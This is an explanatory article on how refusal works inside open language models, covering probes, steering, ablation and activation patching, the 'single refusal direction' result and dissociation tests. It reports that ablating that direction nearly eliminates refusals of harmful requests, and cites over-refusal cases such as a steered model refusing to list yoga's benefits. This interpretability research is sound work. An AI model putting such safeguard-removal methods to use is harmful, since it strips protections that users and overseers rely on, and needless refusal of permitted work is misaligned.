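# Stages of refusal in language models: detection, decision and execution

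## What does a language model do when it refuses, and how can one look inside?

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train their chat models to refuse requests for things like malware, threats or help with violence, and to answer nearly everything else. This usually works, but some users get harmful answers by wording their requests in particular ways or disguising them (jailbreaks), and models sometimes refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

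People often describe refusal as a sequence of three stages. In detection, the model comes to represent a request as harmful. In decision, it turns that representation into a choice of response, such as refusing, answering or deflecting. In execution, it makes refusal words the likely output. Nobody programmed these stages in. They may correspond to separate machinery that formed during training, or they may just be a convenient way to describe behaviour. To find out, researchers look at the numbers a model computes between the request and the reply. Outsiders can do that only for models whose developers publish the weights, so most of the evidence comes from open families such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

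### From the request to the first word

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to write a blackmail message. The model refused and offered to help with something else. It did a good deal of arithmetic before producing the first word of that reply.

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model's tokenizer, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.

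Chat software wraps the user's words in a template that marks who is speaking and adds a few tokens after the request. In Llama-3 there are five: a marker that ends the user's turn, three tokens that announce the assistant, and a blank line. These tokens have no meaning of their own, but they come after the whole request, so they are a natural place for the model to combine what it has computed about it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear boundary can separate harmful from harmless conversations using the activations (the vectors inside the model) at the tokens that announce the assistant.

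The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3 8B and 80 in the 70B version. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds two updates to it:

x′ = x + a  (attention)

x″ = x′ + m  (MLP)

The attention update a brings in information only from the same position and earlier ones. This is how the word "blackmail" can affect the vector at the closing blank line. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) update m depends only on the vector at its own position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP as a large bank of pattern detectors, each of which adds a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly its pattern is present. Since layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the updates, a fact that many of the tools below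 rely on.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another function turns the logits into probabilities. The model makes a prediction at every position, but the one that starts the reply comes from the answer onset, the position just before the first visible word. If the token chosen there is "I", the software appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token, such as "cannot", repeating this for each token in the reply.

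That first word matters a lot. Arditi and colleagues found that each model family begins its refusals with a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" in Llama and "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" in Qwen. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the output probabilities of models with and without safety training differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer.

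### What post-training adds

A base model, pretrained only on web text, does not refuse anything. It continues text, and may follow a question with another question. Post-training turns it into an assistant, teaching it both to help and to refuse. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), developers typically use some combination of supervised fine-tuning (training on example instructions and answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the kinds of answers human raters prefer) and direct preference optimization (training the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers).

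Much of the base model seems to survive post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) mapped where Llama-3.1 8B stores simple facts, such as which country a city is in, before and after post-training. The two maps correlated at 0.98 or above on all seven datasets. Something similar may hold for harm. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He et al., 2026) found that harmfulness could already be read from the activations of base models, and that post-training mainly strengthened the writing of refusals.

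### Tools that read activations

Lincroft and colleagues distinguish methods that only read a model's activations from methods that change an activation and measure the effect on the output. This distinction matters for almost every result on refusal, because reading activations shows what information is present, but only changing them shows whether the model uses it. The vectors in the following examples have two numbers instead of thousands, and the values are invented.

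A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from prompts they have already labelled. For an activation u it computes

p = σ(w·u + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With u = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the sum comes to 1, and the probe puts the probability of "harmful" at 0.73. The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUC (area under the curve), which equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

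A probe with a high AUC may have found information that the model never uses, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as a main limitation of the method. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also warn that probes pick up correlations and need carefully chosen data. If the harmful prompts are mostly about crime and the harmless ones about grammar and cooking, a probe that has learned topic will look like one that has learned harm. Researchers often retrain the probe on shuffled labels to check that it isn't just memorising, but this control doesn't rule out that the probe has learned topic.

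The difference-of-means direction is simpler still. Researchers average the activations over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then r = (2, 0), and the averages differ only in the first number. This method has much the same weakness as probes, because the direction contains every average difference between the two groups, including differences the researcher did not have in mind.

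Logit attribution measures how far one component pushed the model towards a particular word. Because the final vector is a sum of updates, one can multiply a single update by the word's unembedding vector to get that update's contribution to the word's logit. If an MLP adds (2, −1) at the answer onset, and the vectors for "I" and "Here" are (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), the update adds 1.5 to the logit of "I" and subtracts 1 from the logit of "Here". This is a push of 2.5 towards a refusal-like opening. The example leaves out a normalisation step that real models apply. Weng and colleagues use a related method that compares support for a set of refusal words with support for a set of compliance words just before and just after each update.

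Logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. It misses components that matter because later layers use their results, and a harm detector in an early layer might well be one of these. It can also overstate a component's contribution. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) shows that some components remove what earlier ones wrote, so a contribution that looks large may never reach the output.

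Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is what to count as a part of the model in the first place. Individual neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation z as a combination of a few "features" out of a large dictionary:

z = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. Nearly all the f values are zero for any given input. Training penalises both the error and the total activity. For the blackmail request, the result might be 2.1 times a feature that responds to threats, plus 0.4 times one for letter-writing, plus the remaining error. People name the features by interpreting the texts that activate them, and the names can be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues cite work that puts the error at 1 to 15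 percent of the variance in the activations, and other work in which it shifted the model's predictions far more than random noise did.

### Tools that change activations

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs:

x → x + r

Adding r = (2, 0) to the activation (1, 4) gives (3, 4), and the experimenter checks whether the reply changes. If the model now refuses a harmless request, adding the direction is enough to cause refusal, but this doesn't show that the model normally refuses this way. Adding a large vector can also move activations into regions that no real prompt reaches.

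Ablation asks the reverse question, whether the behaviour survives without something. To ablate a direction, one removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

x → x − (r̂·x) r̂

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ = (1, 0), ablation changes the activation (3, 4) to (0, 4) and leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged. Ablation tends to harm the model's prediction of ordinary text less than steering does. When Arditi and colleagues steered Llama-3 8B by subtracting their refusal direction, the model's prediction error on its own ordinary text rose from 0.195 to 0.441. Ablating the same direction raised it to 0.213.

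The most precise of these tools is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can use two requests that differ in a single word, "Write a blackmail message" and "Write a birthday message". The researcher runs the model on the blackmail request and saves its activations, then runs it on the birthday request, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. The effect is usually measured by a logit difference, here the score for "I" minus the score for "Here". If this is +4 in the blackmail run, −4 in the birthday run and +3 in the patched run, patching that one activation has closed seven eighths of the gap between the two original runs.

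*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from the refusing run into the answering run tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Suppose a model refuses only when a signal for "threat" and a signal for "demand for money" occur together. Copying the threat signal alone into the birthday run then doesn't cause a refusal, but disrupting either signal in the blackmail run prevents one. If the model instead has two redundant detectors, either one will trigger a refusal by itself, and disrupting only one won't prevent it.

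Heimersheim and Nanda describe this kind of redundancy, in which backup components stay idle until another part fails. They cite a study in which these backups compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so an important part can look minor under ablation. They also stress that a patching result applies only to the contrast between the chosen prompts. A blackmail/birthday pair can locate components that respond to that change, but not those that both requests engage equally. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term "strong evidence" for cases where patching restores a behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

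### The single refusal direction

Most current research on how refusal works inside language models builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they recorded activations on 128 harmful instructions from existing safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks such as rewriting a sentence or describing the benefits of college. They then computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at every layer and at each token position in the chat template after the instruction.

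This gave many candidate directions per model, and they kept one based on its effects on a separate small set of prompts. Removing it had to reduce refusals on harmful requests as much as possible while leaving behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and adding it had to produce refusals on harmless requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction from there might just encode the word "I", and removing it would stop the stock phrases without revealing much about refusal.

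In Llama-3 8B, ablating the direction at all layers and positions cut the share of harmful requests the model refused from 95 percent to 1 percent. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse ordinary tasks. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Ablation lowered scores on most general benchmarks by less than one percentage point on average, with a consistent drop only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that touches on sensitive subjects. With the direction ablated, Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when explicitly asked to, so the intervention had not just blocked the words.

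One result fits less well with the paper's title. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama-2 7B without the direction gave harmful answers 79.9 percent of the time when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). With its default system prompt, which contains instructions to be safe, it did so only 22.6 percent of the time. Written instructions could therefore restore much of that model's safe behaviour after the direction was removed. Qwen 7B showed no such effect, even with Llama's system prompt, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The direction seems to control most refusing under the conditions tested, but the data don't show that it is the only route to refusal.

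The results also depend on how one counts refusals. The paper's main score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve strings, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". This score is easy to compute and reproduce, but it makes predictable errors. One modified model, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, explained that the Earth is round. This counted as a non-refusal, although the answer was harmless. Another opened with a stock refusal and then gave the harmful material, and its reply counted as a refusal. To catch such cases, the paper adds a safety score from Llama Guard 2, Meta's model for flagging harmful text. In Llama-3 8B, the share of safe replies fell from 97 to 15 percent under ablation, and a noticeable minority of replies contained neither a refusal phrase nor anything that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

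For quick comparisons they used a measure that needs no full reply. It adds up the probabilities of the tokens that typically begin a refusal, at the answer onset, and takes the log-odds:

log(P / (1 − P))

A refusal probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 2.2, and 0.5 gives 0. For the Llama and Gemma models, the only refusal token is "I". The phrase match and the first-token measure both measure execution, the last of the three stages, so a model that detected the harm and complied anyway would get the same score as one that did not detect it.

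### Harm, refusing, or both?

Arditi and colleagues call their vector the refusal direction, but they say this name describes only what the vector does. They write that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

Their method could not show whether they had found a representation of harm or a command to refuse. The models refused nearly all of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones. For validation and testing, the researchers also filtered out harmful prompts that a model seemed unlikely to refuse and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This was sensible given their aims, but it meant that "harmful" and "about to be refused" went together in practically every example, so the difference between the two averages reflects both. Choosing the candidate with the strongest effect on refusals doesn't separate them either. If refusing depends on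 representing harm, deleting that representation will stop refusals, as deleting a command to refuse would.

An experiment in the paper's appendix supports the harm reading. The researchers compared the directions from four chat models with activations in the corresponding base models. The activations aligned closely with the direction on harmful prompts and much less on harmless ones, even though base models do not refuse. Something was therefore represented along that direction before the models learned to refuse. The yoga reply, in which the steered model mentioned danger, is only weak evidence for the harm reading, because refusals learned in post-training tend to mention harm whatever triggers them.

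Du and colleagues extracted a separate direction from each base model and each post-trained model, and found that the two differed. The post-trained direction also worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the post-trained one. This seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues' finding, but both can probably stand because they tested different things. Arditi and colleagues asked whether the chat model's direction already separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. Du and colleagues asked whether the base model's own contrast yields the same vector, and whether that vector can control refusal. Both results would follow if the post-trained direction combined a part that has tracked harm since pretraining with a part, added in post-training, that drives refusal. Neither study tested for such a mixture, and later work has found several distinct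 refusal directions, which makes a single label even less likely to fit.

Separating the two parts requires prompts where harm and refusal do not occur together, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

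## What does the three-stage account claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Whether such prompts can separate harm from refusal depends on what "separate" means. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several staged accounts of refusal. These researchers differ in how many stages they name and how much they claim about the model's internals, and they often use the same word for different things.

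### Versions of the account

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early version of the account in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, dividing a model's layers into three bands. They trained small classifiers to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, in base and chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. A few layers later, they were more than 95 percent accurate in both base and chat models.

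To see what happened after the early classification, the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to activations from intermediate layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which words the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. In Llama-2 7B Chat, words with a positive tone appeared for harmless requests and words with a negative tone for harmful ones, at around layers 16 to 24. The last layers turned these guesses, which the paper calls "emotion" guesses, into the usual opening words of a reply. Base models didn't show this middle step. The early classification corresponds to detection, the guess is closest to a decision, and the final refinement is execution.

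The evidence for the middle band is the weakest of the three, because it depends on people judging the tone of isolated words. Zhou and colleagues also found that jailbreaks succeeded less often on models with more consistent middle-layer words (a correlation of −0.81), but they compared only seven models.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls the stages detect, route and generate. The test case is political censorship in chat models, most of them Chinese. The same question about Tiananmen Square may get propaganda, a deflection, a refusal or an accurate answer. A concept counts as detected if a linear probe can read it from the activations and the probe passes certain controls. Routing is the learned process that maps a detected concept to one of these behaviours. The third stage, generation, is the resulting behaviour, whether or not it is a refusal, so it is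 broader than execution.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) describe similar stages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. They argue that it detects harm in its middle layers, decides how to respond at around the same depth, and produces the refusal in its last layers.

Other versions of the account have two parts. Weng and colleagues' pathway runs from recognising a request to writing the refusal, with no decision in between. Their "decision score" measures execution, despite its name, because it tracks how strongly MLP updates push towards refusal words. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes two directions in activation space, a recognition axis called "Knowing" and an execution axis called "Acting".

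| Source | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | early classification | positive or negative "emotion" guess | refinement into opening words |
| Frank | detection | routing | part of "output" |
| Kompella and Mahajan | detection | commitment in the middle layers | late writing |
| Weng and colleagues | recognition | no separate stage | refusal writing, measured by a "decision score" |
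| Wu and colleagues | recognition axis | no separate stage | execution axis |

The term "detection" also needs care, because a model may represent more about a request than its refusals depend on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested this in OLMo, an open model, by swapping parts of its moral representation between runs. Swapping larger parts had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at the size produced by swapping a single harm dimension. A probe for "this is wrong" could therefore be accurate and still miss the signal that refusal depends on.

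### A description or a set of parts?

The three-stage account is almost bound to be true as a description of a model's behavior. A model that refuses to write malware and agrees to write recipes must respond to some difference between the two requests, and something has to produce the words of the refusal. One could describe a simple spam filter in the same way. It detects suspicious words, decides that the message is spam and moves it to another folder, even though it only computes one sum and compares it with a cutoff.

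The three-stage account is a stronger claim if the stages are parts of the model. One component or group of components would then represent harm, another would use that representation to choose a response, and researchers could interfere with the second without changing the first. This could easily be false, because refusal might depend on many word patterns that never feed into a common representation of harm, or a probe for harm and the refusal might both reflect a single quantity inside the model.

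Frank makes only the weaker claim. The paper calls the three stages "a descriptive framework, not a directly observed circuit decomposition" and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same results. In the models Frank studied, the political concept becomes readable in early layers and ablation works best in somewhat later ones, but Frank treats this as a finding about depth and doesn't infer from it the order in which the stages run.

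Wu and colleagues claim more than that refusal has stages. They predict that the recognition and execution axes become nearly unrelated in deep layers, and that pushing a model along one axis does not activate the other. The second prediction conflicts with a pipeline. If detection feeds refusal, then making a model represent a harmless request as harmful should produce more refusals.

### What a probe can show about detection

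The usual evidence for detection is a probe, but Frank's paper shows that a probe can be accurate without providing much evidence. Frank wrote 24 prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and paired each with a similar prompt on another subject. The probe used the activation at the last token, which in Qwen3-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, to tell the two groups apart. It classified all 48 prompts correctly at every layer tested, in all nine models.

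Frank then trained the same kind of probe to tell prompts about food from prompts about technology, and another to tell science from history. Both also scored 100 percent. In a final control, Frank randomly shuffled which prompts were labelled "sensitive" and repeated the training 200 times. From the fourth layer of Qwen3-8B onwards, the probes still matched every prompt to its shuffled label.

Suppose two prompts have activations of only two numbers each, (2, 1) and (1, 2), and a probe computes a weighted sum of those numbers and labels the prompt "sensitive" if the result is positive. Weights of (1, −1) give +1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, so only the first is labelled sensitive. Weights of (−1, 1) reverse the labels, (1, 1) makes both sums positive, and (−1, −1) makes both negative. Because the probe can fit every possible labelling, a perfect fit gives no information about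 the prompts.

A third prompt at (1.5, 1.5) lies halfway between the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs, and no weights can make the first two positive and the third negative. Once there are too many prompts for the weights to fit every possible labelling, a perfect fit starts to be informative. Frank's probes had 4,096 weights and only 48 labels to fit, which is far too few labels for that.

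The remedy is to test the probe on prompts it did not see in training. Frank divided the 48 prompts into six parts, trained on five and tested on the sixth, and repeated this for each part. Probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50 percent accuracy, which is chance. With the true labels, accuracy was 73 to 100 percent across eight models. In a harder test, Frank left out a whole topic at a time. For example, a probe might train on Tibet, Hong Kong and three other topics, then classify prompts about Tiananmen. Accuracy at each model's best layer ranged from 93.8 to 100 percent.

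That last range somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy, since Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Averaged over a band of middle and late layers fixed in advance, accuracy was 78.8 percent for GLM-4 and 83.3 percent for Phi-4, although six of the eight models lost no more than 6 points. Held-out testing also doesn't establish what the probe detects. Every sensitive prompt concerned Chinese politics and the matched prompts did not, so the probe may be detecting text about the Chinese government rather than political sensitivity.

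Zhou and colleagues held out 30 percent of their prompts for testing, so memorisation can't explain their results. But they took the harmful prompts from published benchmarks and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus write the harmless ones. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising where a prompt came from. Accuracy was already close to 80 percent after a single layer, which suggests that wording alone accounts for much of the difference.

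### Four levels of evidence

Frank proposes ranking claims that a model "encodes" something by the strength of the evidence:

1. A probe separates the prompts used to train it.
2. A probe correctly classifies prompts from a category left out of training.
3. Ablating the probed direction changes the model's behaviour.
4. The way the model fails after ablation shows what the direction carried.

The fourth level matters because ablation may remove more than the researcher intended. When Frank ablated the political direction, three of four models gave mostly or partly accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but confused events, for example putting Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen. In that model, the direction apparently encoded facts about the topic as well as the policy on how to discuss it.

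This ranking helps in judging whether a direction matters to behaviour, but it is much less useful for judging whether two stages are separate. For example, Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction easily reaches the third level, yet their experiments leave it unclear whether the direction represents harm or a command to refuse.

### One signal, two thresholds

Psychologists who study brain injuries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Davies's *Double Dissociation* describes Hans-Lukas Teuber's 1955 discussion of temporal lobe injuries that made it harder to tell things apart by sight. If a patient with such an injury can still tell things apart by touch, this is a single dissociation, in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. Teuber noted that it might mean only that sight is more vulnerable to this kind of damage. If a second patient, with an injury elsewhere, had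 trouble telling things apart by touch but not by sight, the two cases would form a double dissociation. This would be much better evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

Many results on refusal are single dissociations. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. With only one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 96 percent of its harm detection, as measured by a probe, but only 16 percent of its refusal gap, the study's measure of refusing. This result suggests but does not establish that refusal has its own mechanism, which needs the later loops.

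A model with a single mechanism could give the same result. Suppose a model has one internal signal for harm. A researcher's probe reports harm whenever the signal is above 1, and the model refuses whenever the signal is above 3. The blackmail request normally raises the signal to 4, so the probe reports harm and the model refuses. Now suppose an intervention halves the signal to 2.

| Signal | Probe reports harm (above 1) | Model refuses (above 3) |
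|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | yes | yes |
| 2 (halved) | yes | no |

The intervention eliminated refusal and left detection intact, but it changed only the strength of one signal. The threshold of 1 is part of the probe, not the model. A sensitive probe can pick up a signal much too weak to affect the model's behaviour, so "detection" will tend to survive almost any damage.

Davies calls this kind of result a resource artefact, a term from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Shallice's example was a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so this pattern doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

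Frank's working definition of routing has this weakness. Frank infers routing when an intervention changes the response but leaves detection intact, and the halved signal meets that definition. A similar problem arises with Yi-1.5-9B. Probes found political sensitivity in the model, but it never refused the political prompts in English. Frank takes this as direct evidence that routing is a separate learned function, but the results would look the same if Yi's signal never got above the refusal threshold.

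### What would rule out a single signal?

The most direct test is to look for the reverse dissociation, where detection fails but the model still refuses. In the example this is impossible, because the signal would have to be below 1 and above 3 at once. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove a general version for studies of visual awareness. Suppose that two measures depend on one signal, and that neither ever falls when the signal rises. If refusal goes up between two conditions while detection goes down, the signal must have both risen and fallen. That is impossible, so the two measures can't both depend on that signal alone.

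It is easy to apply this test wrongly. Here are three invented interventions, with the share of normal detection and refusal that remains after each:

| Intervention | Detection | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 80% |

Intervention A spares detection more than refusal, and intervention B spares refusal more than detection. This is not enough to show a double dissociation, because A leaves more of both than B does, so A might have weakened one signal slightly and B might have weakened the same signal severely. A single signal cannot explain the difference between A and intervention C, because detection is lower and refusal is higher under C than under A. Davies, following Shallice, concludes that showing a double dissociation requires comparing each measure across interventions, and that the two comparisons must point in opposite directions.

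With more conditions, one can plot detection against refusal and check whether all the points lie on one rising curve. *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (Stephens, Matzke and Hayes, 2019) applied a statistical version of this test, called state-trace analysis, to well-known experiments on reasoning and category learning. Many effects that psychologists had cited as evidence for two separate processes were also compatible with a single process.

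The looped model gives three such points. Relative to full depth, detection was 0.961 with one loop and 1.003 with two, while refusal was 0.161 with one loop and 0.779 with two. Both are 1 at full depth by definition. Apart from a difference of 0.003 in detection, which is probably noise, the points lie on a rising curve. Either a single signal that grows with each loop or separate stages would explain them.

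### The reverse dissociation in a pipeline

If the stages run in series, refusal depends on detection, so destroying detection should destroy refusal too. Damage alone should therefore never produce the reverse dissociation, in which refusal survives without detection.

Davies describes a case like this from research on memory. In the 1960s the leading model was serial: information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. This could explain the patient HM, who had intact short-term memory but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Then psychologists tested another patient, KF, who could repeat back only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Together, HM and KF formed a double dissociation, which counted against the serial model because there had to be a route into long-term memory that bypassed KF's damaged short-term memory.

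If researchers removed a model's representation of harm and the model still refused harmful requests as before, that would be good evidence that detection and refusal are separate. It would also be evidence that refusal does not need that representation, which would count against a simple pipeline in which refusal depends on detection.

A pipeline does allow another kind of reverse dissociation, because researchers can switch a later stage on as well as off. Suppose they disable the later stage while the model reads the blackmail request, and the model represents harm but does not refuse. They then activate the same stage while the model reads a request about yoga, and it refuses without representing harm. A single signal can't explain both results, because detection is high and refusal is low in the first case, while the reverse is true in the second. Arditi and colleagues ablated and added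 their direction in much the same way, but they did not separately measure whether the model still represented harm.

A result counts as a dissociation only if detection survives when measured at a layer after the intervention. Within one pass through the model, later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so if a researcher intervenes at layer 20 and reads the probe at layer 10, the probe's result will stay the same however the model works.

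### Mediation and order

If refusal works as a pipeline, detection should also affect it through the steps in between, which is called mediation. To test this, a researcher changes the early signal while holding a later component at its original value. Suppose replacing the harm signal in the blackmail run lowers the refusal score from +4 to −4. If the score falls only to +2 when the later component is held fixed, three quarters of the effect passes through that component. This result would be hard to explain in the threshold example, which has no separate component between the signal and the comparison with 3. Weng and colleagues ran a test of this type and found that restoring later MLP updates removed much of the effect of changing earlier attention.

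*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives related evidence about attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. In Qwen3-8B, disabling one "gate" head at layer 17 weakened the push towards refusal from five of six later heads, which shows that the later heads partly depend on the gate. But the effects are small. Swapping the gate's activation between matched prompts closed only about 1 percent of the gap between them, so most of the computation must also run through other components.

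Evidence about order is easier to get but harder to interpret. In the same model, Frank's detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16, just before the gate. This order fits a pipeline, but a single signal that builds up gradually would give a similar one. For example, if the signal grew by 1 at each layer and the threshold for refusal were 2 higher than the probe's, the signal would pass the probe's threshold two layers earlier.

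Interventions at different depths are more informative. Kompella and Mahajan gave Sarvam-30B harmful requests that it had previously answered, and added a harm direction at every step of generation. Adding it at layer 8 turned 93 percent of the answers into refusals, compared with 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. They conclude that the model commits to a response at around layers 11 and 12. This seems reasonable, though there might also just be too few layers left after that point to turn a harm signal into refusal words.

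Their results also show why the angle between two directions is poor evidence on its own. The harm direction was almost perpendicular to the change in activations that accompanies refusing, with a cosine between −0.10 and 0.10 at every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel), yet adding the harm direction caused refusals. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and one component can read a signal along one direction and write its result along another.

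### How strong is a double dissociation?

Even a well-measured double dissociation does not prove that two processes are separate, because a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations, as Dunn and Kirsner (1988) warned in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*. This is consistent with Schmidt and Biafora's proof, which assumes that neither measure falls as the signal rises. That assumption can fail in language models. When Kompella and Mahajan amplified the components that write refusals in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, refusals rose to 59 percent and then levelled off, and stronger amplification broke the model's output. A signal that helps at moderate strength and does damage at high strength could produce a double dissociation by itself.

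Two stages may also share most of their components. Davies gives an example in which two tasks both use the same two components, but one task relies more on the first and the other relies more on the second. Partial damage to each component then produces a double dissociation, even though both components serve both tasks. If refusal worked this way, its stages would differ in degree, and trying to edit one would usually disturb the other. Davies thinks a double dissociation supports separate parts when separate parts are the best available explanation, which depends on what other explanations people have thought of and tested.

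Chance can also produce a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett built an artificial neural network with a single mechanism and still found apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to ordinary variation in the network's performance (*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, 1998). Refusal researchers often search through hundreds of attention heads or features, so a few will probably look selective by luck. A dissociation found this way needs to appear again on prompts not used in the search, and to be clearly larger than the effect of random changes of the same size.

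## Can a model recognise harm without refusing, and refuse without recognising harm?

In the prompts that researchers use to find refusal directions, harm and refusal nearly always occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by including prompts that models get wrong. They sorted instructions without jailbreak wording into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused.

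### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction, such as "cake" in "How to make a cake", and at the last token of the whole prompt (the answer onset), which belongs to the chat template. The model can draw on the full instruction at both positions. They studied the template because models refused far fewer harmful instructions when its closing tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal often forms there.

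At each position, they located the centre of the activations for refused harmful instructions and the centre for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which centre was closer to the prompts that the model had got wrong. One version of the score is

s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, accepted harmless)

where h is the activation for one prompt. If the two cosines are 0.7 and 0.4, s is +0.3, and the prompt lies closer to the refused harmful instructions. The model's mistakes should land in different places depending on what a position encodes:

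| Mistake | Nearer group if the position encodes harm | Nearer group if it encodes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Refused harmless | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. A harmful instruction that the model answered still lay near the other harmful ones. At the last token of the template, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the same instruction lay near the harmless ones that the model had answered.

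Harmful prompts that the model accepts combine high detection with low refusal, and harmless prompts that it refuses show the reverse. A single signal cannot produce this pattern. The argument depends on the last instruction token being a good place to measure detection. The researchers repeated the analysis at the template tokens and at the tokens just before them, and the last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model. Their measure of detection therefore relies on one token, which makes it sensitive to how an instruction ends.

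The LessWrong summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possibility. Activations at the last template token might still encode harm, and the model might have misjudged the prompts it got wrong. It would then have one estimate of harm that changes between the two positions, and refusal would follow the later estimate. Reading activations can't rule this out, so the researchers used steering.

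### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last template token. In Llama-2 the cosine between them was about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular, like the directions in Sarvam-30B. However, a low cosine is weak evidence that two directions have separate functions. Adding either direction made Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not show whether the harm direction represented harm or was just another way to trigger refusal words.

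To distinguish these, the researchers put each instruction inside a question. The new prompt says what the user wants to do, asks "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for a word that usually begins a helpful reply, while a word that sounds like a refusal means "harmless". The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

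| The user wants to make | Without steering | With harm steering | With refusal steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

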